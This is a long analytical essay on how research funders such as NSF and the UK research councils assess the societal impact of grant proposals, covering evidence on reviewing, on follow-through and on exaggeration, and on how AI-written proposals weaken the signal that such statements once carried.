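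The officers also described vague claims and "cookie cutter language". One gave the example of a claim that a project might someday lead to a more diverse workforce and so make the United States more competitive. Reviewers can do little with such claims except check that each applicant has made one.

Verdín read 82 summaries of projects that the division funded between 2013 and 2015. Of these, 67% proposed activities to engage students or the public and 62% discussed broadening participation, but only 37% mentioned any way of assessing the results. The full proposals may have included more, as they did in environmental biology. Four officers in one division are also a very small sample. But the division funds research on education, so its reviewers should have been more familiar with outreach and training than most reviewers.

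NSF chooses reviewers mainly for their technical knowledge, as Verdín's interviewees confirmed. *Examination of the scientific review process* (2015), a set of suggestions for improving review, asks how an expert on neutron stars is supposed to judge the social value of training one student to make a YouTube video. In surveys for the National Science Board's 2011 review, summarised by Verdín, only 32% of NSF officials thought reviewers understood the Broader Impacts criterion well, and 22% thought applicants did.

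The Board surveyed NSF staff again for its 2025 report. The results appear in the National Science Board's *Policy Recommendations*:

| Question to NSF staff | Intellectual Merit | Both equally | Broader Impacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which criterion do you give more weight? | 61% | 34% | 5% |
| Is it clear how to assess this criterion? | 96% say yes | – | 53% say yes |

Slides that the National Science Board presented in April 2026 give sample sizes of 204 and 232, apparently for weight and clarity respectively. With 204 answers, even a random sample would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points, but that is far too small to change the overall finding. The respondents also work at the agency that runs the process and have every reason to know the rules. In another part of the survey, according to the same slides, only just over half of staff agreed that reviewers were representative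 enough for merit review to achieve its goals.

The staff who favoured Intellectual Merit may not have broken any rule. Verdín wrote that NSF requires equal weight, and the officers she interviewed told their panels so. But *Examination of the scientific review process* points out that NSF's official wording requires "full consideration" of both criteria, not equal weight. A programme officer can fully consider a teaching plan and still decide that it matters less than the experiment. The result on clarity is more troubling for NSF, because nobody can fully consider a criterion they don't know how to assess.

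### Did researchers do what they promised?

Watts and colleagues compared the 158 awarded proposals with each researcher's latest annual report or final report to NSF. The total number of broader impacts fell only slightly, from 534 proposed to 506 reported, and almost all of the shortfall was in one category.

| Kind of activity | Proposed | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| For underrepresented groups | 82 | 39 |
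| All other categories | 452 | 467 |
| Total | 534 | 506 |

Researchers reported more work on infrastructure and dissemination than they had proposed. For underrepresented groups, they promised 82 activities and reported 39, four of which were new. Of the 82 promised, 47 did not appear in the reports, and some of the remaining 35 were smaller than planned.

Watts and colleagues blamed well-meant but inadequate planning. An ecologist may intend to recruit field assistants from a minority group and then advertise in ways that don't reach its members. Summer field courses, which often lead to research careers, may also conflict with a student's need to earn money or look after family. These explanations are plausible, but the files didn't record the reasons for what happened.

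Researchers may have done activities that they did not report. Before 2013 NSF did not require a separate account of broader impacts, and many researchers doubted that it cared about them. Some reports were annual, so researchers could have written them before the activity was due. Watts and colleagues assumed for their analysis that researchers had not done the activities missing from their reports, or had not done them well. Later in the article, they said that many of these were probably "false negatives", meaning that researchers had done the work but not reported it.

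General forgetfulness can't explain the whole gap, though, because it would have reduced the other categories too. Missing details about students might explain it. If a researcher reported training a student but didn't record the student's ethnicity, the activity would count as teaching and be left out of the tally for underrepresented groups. I therefore consider the 47 missing activities good evidence of a problem with these promises, but not a reliable measure of its size.

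Reports can also overstate what researchers did. Nobody checked whether the 506 reported activities happened as described, and a researcher who hopes for another grant has a reason to present them favorably.

Woodson and Boutilier (2023), in *From intent to impact*, used public documents to look beyond environmental biology. They compared a representative sample of NSF abstracts from 2014 to 2017 with the project outcomes reports, short accounts that researchers write for the public when a grant ends. Researchers reported significantly fewer broader impacts than they had proposed, across directorates and types of impact, except that impacts serving already advantaged groups increased.

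This result differs from the near-stable total in environmental biology, and the different documents the studies compared may partly explain why. Watts and colleagues compared full proposals with the reports that researchers send to NSF. Woodson and Boutilier compared one short public text with another, and a researcher could omit an activity from either. Woodson and Boutilier declined to conclude that scientists had been delinquent or disingenuous, and questioned whether existing methods could capture the quality of an impact. In both studies, though, researchers were least likely to report the activities meant for people whom science has served badly.

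Woodson and Boutilier had also examined who stood to gain, using the abstracts of 300 nanotechnology grants from 2013 to 2017. They judged that 109 of the grants had an element that would help marginalised communities or reduce inequality. That benefit was intrinsic to the research in only nine. In nearly all the rest, it came from bringing women and minorities into the project or into science more widely. That may be well worth doing, but it isn't evidence that the technology itself would help poorer people.

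### Better tools, but little new evidence

The field for project outcomes reports, which should make follow-up much easier, is empty for most awards in NSF's downloadable data, according to *From Funding to Findings (FIND)* (2025). A study that uses only the awards with reports may over-represent conscientious researchers. The paper describes a new open database that links NSF awards to publications, which will help people who study scientific output more than those who want to know what happened to a school workshop.

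In the doctoral dissertation *Natural language processing for supporting impact assessment of funded projects*, Han (2025) used machine learning to sort project reports by the kinds of impact researchers described. Han had to develop a classification scheme because no comprehensive one existed and reports followed no standard format across fields. Such software could make it easy to repeat the comparison by Watts and colleagues across all of NSF, but it would still be classifying researchers' own descriptions of their work.

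### Why counting activities does not measure benefit

Nearly all of these studies count what researchers promised or reported, so a single guest lecture counts as much as a three-year partnership with a school district. The method that Watts and colleagues used gives no extra credit for quality. Nadkarni and Stasch made the related point that a superficial effect on many people may matter less than a lasting effect on a few.

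Counting categories of activity can also favour the wrong proposals. Watts and colleagues wrote that, before 2013, applicants often treated the criterion as a checklist and tried to include as many kinds of activity as possible, sometimes regardless of whether they could carry them out. An ecologist who promised one excellent training programme would have scored one out of five, while a colleague who wrote a vague sentence for each category might have scored higher, if the sentences were still specific enough to meet the coding rules.

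A count also doesn't show which activities researchers would have carried out anyway. The little evidence on this comes from asking them. Hallienn, as summarised by Verdín, studied 31 engineering faculty who held NSF's early-career awards. Of these, 80% viewed the criterion favourably, but only half said they would have kept up the same level of socially relevant activity without the requirement. Taken at face value, this suggests that the rule led some scientists to do more. But the sample is small, and its members aren't typical, because NSF gives these awards to people who combine research with teaching.

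NSF requires researchers who run its summer programmes for undergraduates to track how many participants later enter graduate school or publish research, Verdín reports. But without a comparison group, those figures mostly show that the programmes attract students already inclined towards research.

### A bad idea, or a good one that NSF never applied?

Many defenders of Broader Impacts accept most of this record but blame how NSF has run the requirement. Kimmerling, Vernon and colleagues, writing in 2026 for the Association of Science and Technology Centers (ASTC) with co-authors from the Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, argued that societal benefits have never received equal treatment in practice. Reviewers use them as a check box or a tie-breaker. Universities see that good plans go unrewarded, so they invest little in them, and the plans stay weak. Two decades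 earlier, the essay on the Committees of Visitors had similarly argued that clearer wording would not be enough and that scientific culture had to change.

Some opponents argue that the benefits of science are "unpredictable in detail but certain in gross", which resembles Polanyi's argument. According to *"Broader Impacts" or "Responsible Research and Innovation"?*, this criticism is common among mathematicians.

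The evidence on review mostly supports the defenders' account. Reviewers who skip the criterion, or treat it as pass or fail, have not seriously tested it, and neither has an agency where nearly half the staff are unsure how to assess it. NSF's failure to follow up on promises and the lack of support for researchers are further evidence for that account. In Nagy's survey of 124 grant holders, which Verdín also summarises, respondents had plenty of experience with broader impact activities but little training in community work and little confidence that they could evaluate it. Their universities praised such work in public but did not recognise it in promotion decisions.

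Roberts's results are harder for the criterion's defenders to explain. Those researchers had paid the criterion more attention than most. They wrote more as a result, but their claims of practical benefit still had no connection with plans to reach users. Similarly, when NSF enforced the rule in 2002, applicants complied and, in electrical engineering at least, reviewers did too, but panels remained inconsistent. NSF tried again in 2013, and most of its staff still favoured Intellectual Merit in 2025. After nearly three decades, the difficulty of applying the criterion has to count as evidence about the criterion itself, since panels of scientists must be able to use it.

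The defenders can fairly reply that NSF changed the instructions far more than the process. It kept choosing reviewers for their technical expertise. Oxley and Gulbrandsen's observations of panels at other funders also suggest that a better procedure can make panels more consistent, though consistent scores can still be wrong.

The argument from unpredictability applies to the uses of a discovery, not to activities such as recruiting students from a nearby community college. Recruiting takes planning, money and follow-up, but it doesn't require predicting scientific results. For activities like that, the missing 47 look like a failure to carry out the plans. Neither side has the evidence it needs on claims about what the research will lead to, because none of these studies compared proposals' ratings with the benefits that followed.

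Kimmerling and colleagues claim that full use of the criterion would help NSF select projects with a higher return. That goes well beyond the evidence, but NSF could test it by adopting their first proposal, scoring the two criteria separately, in some panels. It could then see whether different projects won and follow them long enough to learn their effects. Congress requested part of this work in a 2022 law, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Title 42, §19051*, which gave NSF 120 days to commission an independent assessment of how it applies the criterion across the agency. It also required NSF to fund better tools for measuring and documenting the effects of research on society.

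## Why did the UK adopt Pathways to Impact and then drop it?

Britain's research councils introduced Pathways to Impact in 2009 to make applicants plan how people outside universities might use their research. They abolished it in March 2020, when Boris Johnson's government wanted less paperwork in science funding. By then one council's own review had found serious faults in how researchers wrote the plans and how panels judged them. It was much less clear whether the requirement had changed what researchers did.

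### What applicants had to write

Applicants described who outside academia might benefit from the research, and how, in an Impact Summary of up to 4,000 characters. They also attached a two-page Pathways to Impact plan setting out what they would do to make those benefits more likely. When it reviewed the rule, the councils' umbrella body, Research Councils UK (RCUK, 2015), explained that it wanted applicants to think about both questions before the research began.

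Bennett (2014), in *Writing about Impact in a RCUK Grant Application*, gathered the councils' scattered guidance into one document for researchers at the University of Essex. A plan had to describe the activities, their timetable and cost, who would run them, and how the team would know whether they had worked. Applicants could ask for money to hold events or employ a specialist. The councils warned against vagueness and listing "routine activities for University research posts", so applicants had less room than their NSF counterparts to present ordinary academic work as a benefit to society.

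*10 lessons from grant proposals* (2016), by the training consultancy Fast Track Impact, shows how much plans could differ. It compared the plans behind six REF case studies that earned the top score with the plan behind one that scored lower. In one of the top-scoring cases, the team that put the records of London's Old Bailey criminal court online had identified three groups of users and asked them to comment on a draft of the project. The lower-scoring plan named government departments and "future buyers" as its audiences, and promised meetings and policy briefs.

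The consultancy began with successful cases, so its comparison can't show that detailed planning produces impact. Most of the top-scoring researchers it contacted had applied for their grants before the councils required a plan. This shows that some researchers planned for impact without being told to, but it isn't evidence against the rule, because research can take a long time to have an impact.

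### Could a weak plan sink a proposal?

Research quality counted for more than the impact plan, but a weak plan could still hurt a strong proposal. RCUK's *Pathways to Impact* (2016) called research excellence the "primary criterion", and academics who had chaired panels at the Arts and Humanities Research Council told Essex staff that impact was secondary. Bennett concluded that an average project with an excellent plan would not get funded, while an excellent project with an average plan might lose to one that was good on both counts.

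In RCUK's *Outputs / Dissemination / Impact*, the arts council told reviewers not to penalise excellent research "without obvious or immediate impact". Reviewers could grade the impact as adequate if the applicant explained convincingly why no beneficiary outside academia could be named yet. They were to mark down applicants who had given the matter too little thought. Bennett, a university adviser, still advised "strongly against" telling a council that a project had no potential for impact.

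The councils tightened the rule after their 2015 review. For panels meeting after 1 April that year, they would not let a grant start without an acceptable plan. But a council could choose a project for its science and then ask for a better plan before releasing the money, so the new condition was more likely to delay a grant than to stop it.

### A plan or a forecast?

In January 2020 the UK government's *Boost for UK science with unlimited visa offer*, the press release announcing the rule's abolition, called it an "unnecessary requirement to precisely forecast the long-term benefits" of unpredictable projects. A columnist in Research Professional News did not recognise that description, and objected that misrepresenting an old policy is a bad sign when announcing a new one.

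The columnist was right about the official rule. According to Bennett's digest, the councils did not expect applicants or reviewers to predict a project's impact, and wanted certainty only about the activities. Bournemouth University's *Why do I need to think about the impact of my research?* told the university's researchers the same thing.

A hydrologist, for example, could promise to meet the Environment Agency twice a year and share early results. She could keep that promise even if the agency never used her work, and a reviewer could judge whether the meetings were sensible without guessing what she would discover.

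But the Impact Summary asked who might benefit and how, which is hard to answer without some forecasting. Competition also pushed applicants to sound certain. Bennett advised that the best summaries identified a problem outside academia "that the project will fix", a much stronger claim than the councils required. The government's description of the rule was wrong, but it was closer to what some applicants had learned to write.

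### What the councils found when they looked

The most revealing official review came from the Science and Technology Facilities Council (STFC), which funds astronomy and particle physics. Richard Holliman of the Open University chaired the review and summarised its findings in a blog post, *Pathways to excellence in public engagement* (Holliman, 2018). The review team gathered evidence from STFC's researchers and their reported results, and concluded that the system was "struggling to consistently deliver" well-resourced activities.

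Researchers were confused about how academic and non-academic impact differed, and about whether they needed a good plan to get funded. Panels judged the plans inconsistently, and it was still unclear what counted as "acceptable" three years after the councils had made an acceptable plan a condition of funding. NSF had much the same problem with its own criterion.

Lack of funding was a large part of the problem. Panels gave priority to what they saw as genuine research costs, so applicants learned not to ask for impact funding and promised activities without a budget. STFC did little to check progress once a grant had begun. Most researchers relied on established ways of presenting information to an audience, such as talks, and few worked with the people who might use their results. Researchers recorded more activities than before, but STFC still could not measure the effects rigorously.

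STFC's fields are an unfavourable test, because few people outside universities can use a measurement of a distant galaxy. STFC also ran separate schemes for public engagement, which gave researchers another place to ask for money. But evidence from the University of Oxford suggests that the weaknesses extended beyond STFC. A member of staff there read more than a hundred plans that researchers submitted to several funders in 2019. Almost all the researchers promised some public engagement, typically websites, school visits or festivals, but few asked for money to pay for it or explained how it would lead to the benefit they claimed.

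Richard Watermeyer interviewed academics and engagement staff across the UK and heard similar complaints about what happened after the award. His interviewees in *Impact ‘agenda’ or impact ‘phantom’?* said that funders neither followed up on researchers' promises nor audited the impact money, and that researchers often spent that money on other things. He gives no figures, so his account can't show how common this was.

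The review made nine recommendations. Holliman thought STFC could fix every problem the review had found, and he wanted panels to have access to people who knew how to assess impact. The councils abolished Pathways to Impact plans less than eighteen months after he published his summary.

### How the councils dropped it

Pressure had come from Downing Street in 2019, when Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's most senior adviser, hosted a meeting with leading mathematicians. Dorothy Bishop, an Oxford neuropsychologist who attended, said that removing the impact sections emerged there as a priority and that the policy was "definitely coming from Dominic Cummings" (*Reforms put science at heart of UK’s post-Brexit policy agenda*, Times Higher Education, 2020).

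The executive committee of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the councils' parent body, agreed in December 2019 to remove both texts. Research Professional News revealed the decision in January 2020, citing a leaked internal memo that said the aim was to reduce bureaucracy. The government confirmed it on 26 January, in a package that also included up to £300 million for mathematics and a new visa for scientists. From 1 March, applicants to the research councils no longer had to submit either text.

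UKRI gave two further reasons. It had found that the sections helped little in making funding decisions, according to the University of Westminster's *What we know about changes to Impact in UKRI proposals*. It also said that impact had become a core consideration throughout the application, so a separate section was no longer needed.

Both reasons could be true. If every applicant had learned to plan well, the plans would all be good and would not help a panel choose between proposals. But the plans also would not help a panel that had no clear standard for judging them, and STFC's review points to that explanation.

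### Had it changed research culture?

UKRI's second reason depends on the claim that a decade of writing plans had changed how researchers thought. Research Impact Canada's *Not a Requiem for Impact* quotes James Wilsdon agreeing that abolition was "a reflection of impact's maturity". Kieran Fenby-Hulse, impact manager at Teesside University, called UKRI's claim bold, citing a 2017 survey by Vitae, a research careers organisation. In that survey, 35% of early-career researchers had never heard of Pathways to Impact and another 35% had heard of it but didn't know what it was.

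That is a poor result after eight years of the requirement. It may understate the effect on people who led grant applications, which many early-career researchers had probably never done. But a change in research culture should reach the next generation, and on this evidence most of them did not know what the plans were.

Watermeyer was also sceptical. Most of the people he spoke to thought that such requirements did more to inhibit academics' contributions to society than to help them. Some said they had specialists ghost-write the statements. People who agree to talk about engagement may have stronger views than their colleagues, so this doesn't establish what most academics thought.

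Even if the culture did change, Pathways to Impact may not have been the cause. Universities had a financial reason to care about impact through the REF, which raised impact's weight from 20% of the assessment in 2014 to 25% in the next round. The councils introduced their rule for all applicants at about the same time, so there was no comparison group, and UKRI offered no measurement to support its claim. Fenby-Hulse conceded that the plans encouraged researchers to engage with the wider world, but doubted that they had produced significant benefits "that would otherwise not have happened".

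### Relief and regret

Many researchers were pleased that Pathways to Impact was dropped. Bishop thought that asking mathematicians to predict the impact of highly theoretical work could be "crazy", but she worried about a political adviser dictating the agenda. Graeme Reid, a professor of science policy at University College London, told Times Higher Education that the plans had relied on "unsubstantiated speculation".

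David Phipps, who manages research services at York University in Canada, welcomed the change for a different reason. In his article for Research Impact Canada, he argued that applicants could put a separate impact section together at the last minute, and that reviewers could reward excellent science even if that section was poor. He expected that if impact was part of the main proposal, reviewers would have to judge it together with the science.

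Jude Fransman of the Open University expected the opposite in *Removing pathways to impact could see research lose its way* (2020). Fransman accepted that the old form had no clear assessment criteria. But it made applicants think about who would use the research and what those people wanted, and it let reviewers check whether partners had helped design the project. Fransman predicted that without a replacement, reviewers would go back to judging academic excellence, contributions to the discipline and fit with the councils' priorities.

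The form also had a use unrelated to selecting proposals. Staff at the Institute of Development Studies used the plans to find out which of more than 200 projects they could introduce to policymakers. They described the plans as often "pretty thin", and many researchers saw them as a tick-box exercise, but even a thin plan gave the staff somewhere to start. In the University of Oxford's *What do the recent changes to Pathways to Impact mean*, a member of staff valued the form because it prompted researchers to ask for help.

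### Impact moves into the main proposal

Applicants still had to write about impact after March 2020. UKRI moved it into the "case for support", the document that describes the research itself, but allowed no extra pages, as Laegran warned Edinburgh researchers in *UKRI*. Applicants had fewer forms to complete, but anything they wrote about impact took space from the science. An astronomer who described a project with schools, for example, had less room to describe her observations.

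Each council then made its own arrangements. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) stopped treating impact as a separate criterion and told reviewers to consider it as part of a proposal's quality, according to the University of Bath. The Oxford member of staff who had read the 2019 plans compared the standard guidance of five science councils later in 2020:

| Council | What it asked of applicants | What it asked reviewers to consider |
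|---|---|---|
| Engineering and physical sciences | Explain the wider context and who may benefit | Whether the approach is suited to achieving impact |
| Biology | Describe routes to impact within the research plan, not as a separate work package | Whether the project has plans for achieving economic and social impact |
| Environment | Explain how they will enable economic and societal impact | Scientific impact, and any extra impact a partner might bring |
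| Astronomy and particle physics (STFC) | Use its separate schemes for public engagement | Economic impact |
| Medicine | Say how they might achieve impact and get results to health services | Social and economic impact, as a stated criterion |

Environmental scientists therefore had to write about their work's benefits to society, but the instructions to reviewers barely mentioned those benefits. Critics of dropping Pathways to Impact had feared this kind of neglect, though we can't tell from the guidance alone how reviewers behaved.

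STFC soon changed its approach. By December 2021, it was telling applicants for its larger group grants that they could still include an impact plan in the case for support if the plan was specific to each project (STFC, 2021). It also gave them examples of good and poor planning. Its reviewers had called for clearer guidance in 2018, when the plans were still compulsory.

Researchers elsewhere kept asking how they should address impact. In January 2022 UKRI opened a four-week consultation on the question, but said it did not intend to bring back the old form. It asked how applicants were building impact into their proposals and how reviewers and panels were assessing it. UKRI had justified abolishing the form two years earlier by saying that impact was already a core consideration throughout the process.

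NERC, the environmental research council, still expected applicants to think about impact after it dropped the separate plan. Its *What to include in your application* (2023) told all applicants for grants and fellowships to consider how they might achieve impact outside science, and explained that evidence of impact helped the council show government why environmental science deserved continued support.

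### A natural experiment that nobody seems to have used

The abolition offered a rare chance to study the effect of an impact requirement, because applicants had to submit a plan in February 2020 but not in March. Researchers with access to UKRI's files could compare proposals from similar applicants in the two months to see whether the March applicants planned fewer activities, named fewer partners or asked for less money for impact. They could then check what each group did after winning a grant. If nothing changed, the plans had probably been just paperwork. A drop in the number of partners named would lend support to Fransman's fears.

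The comparison would be imperfect. The Covid-19 pandemic closed schools and cancelled public events in the same month, and EPSRC changed its other review criteria on the same day. All the councils dropped the rule together, so none could serve as a control. But it would still be informative to examine the text of proposals that researchers had largely drafted before the pandemic, and to compare the councils with funders that kept asking for impact statements.

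Nobody appears to have published such a study. The Oxford staff member promised a full analysis comparing the 2019 plans with later applications, but no results seem to have followed. UKRI's 2022 consultation collected opinions on the new arrangements and did not examine research outcomes.

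## Did researchers believe what they wrote?

In anonymous interviews, some researchers have admitted exaggerating the likely benefits of their work to win grants, but nobody has measured how many do this. People who call impact statements insincere may mean any of three behaviours, which need different evidence and do different kinds of harm.

### Exaggeration, boilerplate and rationalisation

Imagine a physicist who wants to study an odd magnetic material because its behaviour puzzles her. She thinks there is a small chance it could one day improve computer memory. If she writes that the project will transform data storage, she is exaggerating, because she claims more than she believes. If she writes that she will train two students and share her results with industry, she may believe every word, but this is boilerplate that would suit almost any physics project. If she looked for a use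 only when she reached the impact section, she is rationalising, even if the use is real, because it had no part in her choice of project.

Exaggeration can lead reviewers to fund the wrong projects, while boilerplate doesn't help them judge proposals at all. Rationalisation matters more to a funder who hopes to steer researchers towards different questions than to one who is only choosing among projects, since a project can be useful whatever its author's motives.

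### What academics admitted

The best-known evidence on exaggeration comes from Chubb and Watermeyer's *Artifice or integrity in the marketization of research impact* (2017), which analysed what 50 academics in the UK and Australia said about impact statements. Chubb had conducted the interviews for a doctoral thesis, *Instrumentalism and epistemic responsibility* (2017), which covers 51 interviews and explains how Chubb found the participants.

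Thirty of the interviewees worked at one research-intensive British university and 21 at a similar one in Australia. Most were mid-career or senior. In Britain, Chubb started from a research-office list of more than 500 grant applications, including failed ones, and invited people from a range of disciplines. Five of the British participants held special awards for developing the impact of their research, and Chubb invited them because the study's funding required it. In Australia, the research office suggested the names. Most of the interviews took place in 2011 and 2013.

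Chubb's planned questions covered what impact meant, how people felt about it, what made it difficult, and how it affected academic freedom. They did not cover exaggeration, but people admitted to it in their answers.

Some researchers spoke about their own impact statements. A British chemistry professor said, "if I want to do basic science, I have to tell you lies". In another remark, a chemistry professor said, "would I believe it? No, would it help me get the money – yes". A biologist seemed untroubled by feedback that the impact statement in an application was "a bit exaggerated".

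Other academics were describing their colleagues. A British languages lecturer had seen applicants who ignored the impact question and applicants who wrote "something that I don't believe". An Australian law professor said that any academic who had never bluffed or embellished to get a grant would be in trouble with their head of department. Several of the most striking quotations are attributed to speakers with the same description, such as a male chemistry professor in the UK, so a few outspoken people may account for many of them.

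The interviewees mostly justified exaggeration by pointing to the competition for money. "It's survival," said an Australian finance professor, adding that "people write fiction all the time, it's just a bit worse". A British music professor thought people might invent an impact to protect a discipline under attack. Others regarded impact as separate from research. A scientist who holds that view can overstate the uses of their research without feeling that this compromises the science, even if they would never alter a measurement.

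Many researchers also believed that funders wanted them to predict the actual impact of their work, as the British government later claimed. Chubb thought these researchers had misread the rules.

The dissenters worked mostly in applied fields. An Australian health scientist said that everything she did was meant to improve children's lives, so she had no need to invent a purpose. A British archaeologist called the effort of securing wider benefits "a minor tax" on a privileged job. An Australian education professor trusted academic reviewers not to be impressed by claims applicants had added to please management.

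Chubb and Watermeyer's *Impact sensationalism* quotes a response from Aidan Byrne, a former head of the Australian Research Council, that a small number of proposals had gone too far but most were accurate. Byrne could know about far more proposals than any interviewee, but he had also run the agency whose rule was being criticized, and he gave no figures.

### How common is it?

The press treated the interviews as an answer to this question. Times Higher Education, for example, ran the headline *Academics ‘regularly lie to get research grants’*. Chubb and Watermeyer, whose interviewees had described embellishment in impact statements, complained that sensational headlines had embellished their findings too.

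Interviews can show that some experienced applicants knowingly overstated their impact, and how they justified it to themselves. But we can't estimate a national rate from 50 people at two universities, and Chubb did not claim that they were representative. We also can't assume that those who never mentioned exaggeration were honest, because the planned questions did not ask about it.

The bias could run in either direction. Chubb expected some participants to vent their frustrations in the interview. Others may have held back because Chubb worked in research impact at a British university at the time. To estimate how common exaggeration is, someone would need to survey a random sample of applicants anonymously about their most recent statement. Applicants could say how likely they thought each benefit was, and the researcher could compare their answers with what they had told the funder.

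### The growth of promotional language

The language of funded proposals has become more promotional. In *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts*, Millar, Batalo and Budgell (2022) analysed 901,717 abstracts of projects funded between 1985 and 2020 by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of medical research. They identified 139 adjectives that applicants often used as "hype", such as "novel", "crucial" and "transformative". They included an adjective if they judged more than 30% of its uses to be promotional, meaning that deleting the word or replacing it with a neutral one would lose no information.

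Of the 139 adjectives, 130 became more common. The share of abstracts with at least one rose from 72% to 97%, though that share would also rise if abstracts got longer. Their frequency, a better measure, more than doubled, from about 6,000 to 13,000 per million words, according to Peng, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Promotional language and the adoption of innovative ideas in science*.

This is strong evidence that applicants are promoting their work more heavily, but weak evidence that they are making false claims about impact. "Novel" describes the science rather than its benefits to society, and some research really is crucial. NIH may also have encouraged the trend, since applicants who promise "impactful" and "scalable" research may be repeating what the agency asked for. In a companion article, *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype)* (2022), Millar and colleagues found 138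 of the same adjectives in NIH's funding announcements, where their frequency rose by 41% between 1992 and 2020.

Promotional proposals are somewhat more likely to be funded. *Use of Promotional Language in Grant Applications and Grant Success* (Qiu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) compared more than 11,000 funded and rejected proposals to NIH and the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large private funder in Denmark. At the foundation, hype words made up 1.02% of the text in funded proposals and 0.98% in rejected ones, a difference of about one word in a typical proposal. After adjusting for applicants' track records and other factors, the estimated chance of funding rose from 14% for the least promotional proposals to 22% for the most promotional.

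They could not tell whether the words themselves persuaded anyone. Peng and colleagues, a team with some of the same members, found that proposals with more hype also combined earlier research in more unusual ways and led to papers in more highly cited journals. Some applicants may therefore use stronger words because they have better ideas. Neither team measured benefits outside academia.

### Weaker evidence on boilerplate and rationalisation

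The evidence on boilerplate comes mainly from people who have read many statements. The NSF programme officers complained of "cookie cutter language", and the Oxford staff member kept finding the same few activities. A British psychologist told Chubb that writing "nebulous statements" was possible but would just be "going through the motions". These accounts agree, and the readers had no obvious reason to invent the problem.

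Nobody seems to have published a count of how much text applicants reuse. A funder could easily do this, because software can find repeated passages in thousands of proposals within minutes. Outsiders can't do it while the proposals remain confidential.

Professional impact writers, such as British ghost-writers and the staff of American Broader Impacts offices, probably add to the repetition. A good adviser can turn a vague promise into a workable plan, but one who helps fifty applicants a year has an incentive to reuse wording that has already succeeded. An Australian soil scientist told Chubb that university staff had "polished, worked and manipulated" her draft for a trial of retrospective impact assessment. Storytelling is also a problem in REF case studies, although the university must supply evidence for those.

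Rationalisation is the hardest of the three to detect, because a finished proposal does not show whether the project or its purpose came first. An Australian languages professor described adding a fashionable component that was "tacked on" and that he did not believe in. Roberts found no link between claims of practical benefit and plans to reach users. This is indirect evidence of rationalisation, since we would expect it if many researchers had thought of the benefit late. But they might also have believed in the benefit from the start and not considered how it would come about.

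### When an AI system writes the statement

Applicants no longer need a specialist to produce fluent text. In *The Rise of Large Language Models*, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied the abstracts of confidential NSF and NIH proposals from two large American universities, along with those of all awards the two agencies published from 2021 to 2025. They estimated what share of sentences a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, had modified. They did this by comparing word frequencies with those in abstracts from 2021 and in AI-rewritten versions of the same 2021 abstracts. AI use rose sharply from 2023. Many applicants used almost none, while in another group AI had modified roughly 10–15% of sentences.

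Qian and colleagues then measured how much each abstract differed in meaning from those the same agency had funded the year before. A researcher's proposals tended to be closer to recently funded work when that researcher used more AI. Among NSF awards, moving from low to high AI use was associated with a drop of about five places out of 100 when abstracts were ranked by how much they differed. Rewriting old abstracts with AI did not produce this effect, so a smoother style probably doesn't explain it. The cause remains uncertain, since a researcher in a hurry might both use AI and propose a safer project.

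At NIH, the same increase in AI use was associated with a four-point higher chance of funding, but Qian and colleagues found no clear relationship at NSF. They studied abstracts rather than impact sections, so their results are only indirect evidence that AI makes impact statements more alike. Studies of wording also miss some uses of AI. *Analysis of Potential Generative AI Use in Abstracts of KAKENHI-Funded Projects* (2026), on Japanese grants, points out that outsiders can't easily tell when somebody developed a research question in conversation with a chatbot.

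*FundingClaw* (2026) describes a system that writes whole proposals to fit the templates of four agencies and reviews its own drafts, with optional human checks. The system outperformed its rivals on an eight-part scoring scheme. If a program can write a proposal that scores well, a good score is poor evidence that the applicant spent weeks thinking about the proposal.

Economists call this a loss of signalling. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) summarises the theory, which Michael Spence developed in the 1970s. People find a signal more credible when it is hard to send, but it also has to be harder to send for those who lack the quality in question. A researcher with no hospital contacts used to need much longer to write a detailed plan for working with hospitals than one who already worked with doctors. With AI, both can produce one in a few minutes.

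The closest measurement of the consequences comes from freelance work. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) finds that employers on Freelancer.com highly valued tailored applications before large language models arrived, but not afterwards. In a simulation in which written applications carried no information about ability, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Grant reviewers should lose less than employers because they also see a research plan and a publication record, but they often have little besides the text when they judge the impact section.

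Employers stopped rewarding polished writing, but *When Excellence Stops Producing Knowledge* (2026) warns that research funders may continue to reward it after it has lost its value as a signal. The essay accepts that AI helps applicants who write poorly or work in a second language. That is a gain, since good English was never a sensible reason to fund a project. Some signals also remain costly, such as a hospital's written commitment to provide two nurses for a year, which AI can't supply.

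Since July 2025, NIH has refused to treat applications "substantially developed by AI" as the applicant's original work, while NSF encourages applicants to disclose AI use. UKRI announced in September 2026 that it was changing how it assesses grants, partly because of generative AI.

Competition is meanwhile getting tougher. The European Research Council, which funds researchers' own ideas across Europe, received 7,710 applications for its 2027 Starting Grants, 60% more than in the previous round, according to Research POP's *ERC Starting Grant Applications Rise by 60%* (2026). The projected success rate fell from 8.8% to about 4.8%, so more applicants now miss out by a small margin. AI may have contributed to the rise in applications, but the council had also widened eligibility from researchers two to seven years past their PhD to anyone within ten years of it.

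### Why honest applicants start to inflate

Small margins can decide who gets funded. Suppose 100 researchers apply for 20 grants. Ten have science scores high enough to win whatever they write about impact, and 50 have no chance. The other 40 have science scores between 80 and 82 and compete for the remaining ten grants. Reviewers can add up to five points for impact based only on the written statement, and nobody checks later whether the claims were fair.

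Ten of these 40 projects have a likely practical use. If everyone writes honestly, reviewers give each of those ten four points for impact and each of the other 30 one point. The ten finish with 84 to 86 points and the others with 81 to 83, so all ten win.

Now suppose one of the other 30 applicants describes a far-fetched use as though it were likely, and she too gets four points. If her science score was 82, she finishes on 86 and takes a grant from someone with a useful project. Her rivals can do the same. Once they all do, an honest applicant whose project has no clear use finishes on 83 at best, below everyone who exaggerated, so she can't win a grant without exaggerating too, even if she dislikes it.

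| | Everyone is honest | Everyone inflates |
|---|---|---|
| Impact points for the 10 useful projects | 4 | 4 |
| Impact points for the other 30 | 1 | 4 |
| Useful projects among the 10 winners | 10 | 2 or 3 |

When all 40 applicants get the same four points for impact, the science scores determine who wins. If those scores are unrelated to usefulness, about a quarter of the winners will have useful projects, the same as in a lottery. Reviewers may know that everyone exaggerates, but subtracting three points from every applicant would not change the ranking.

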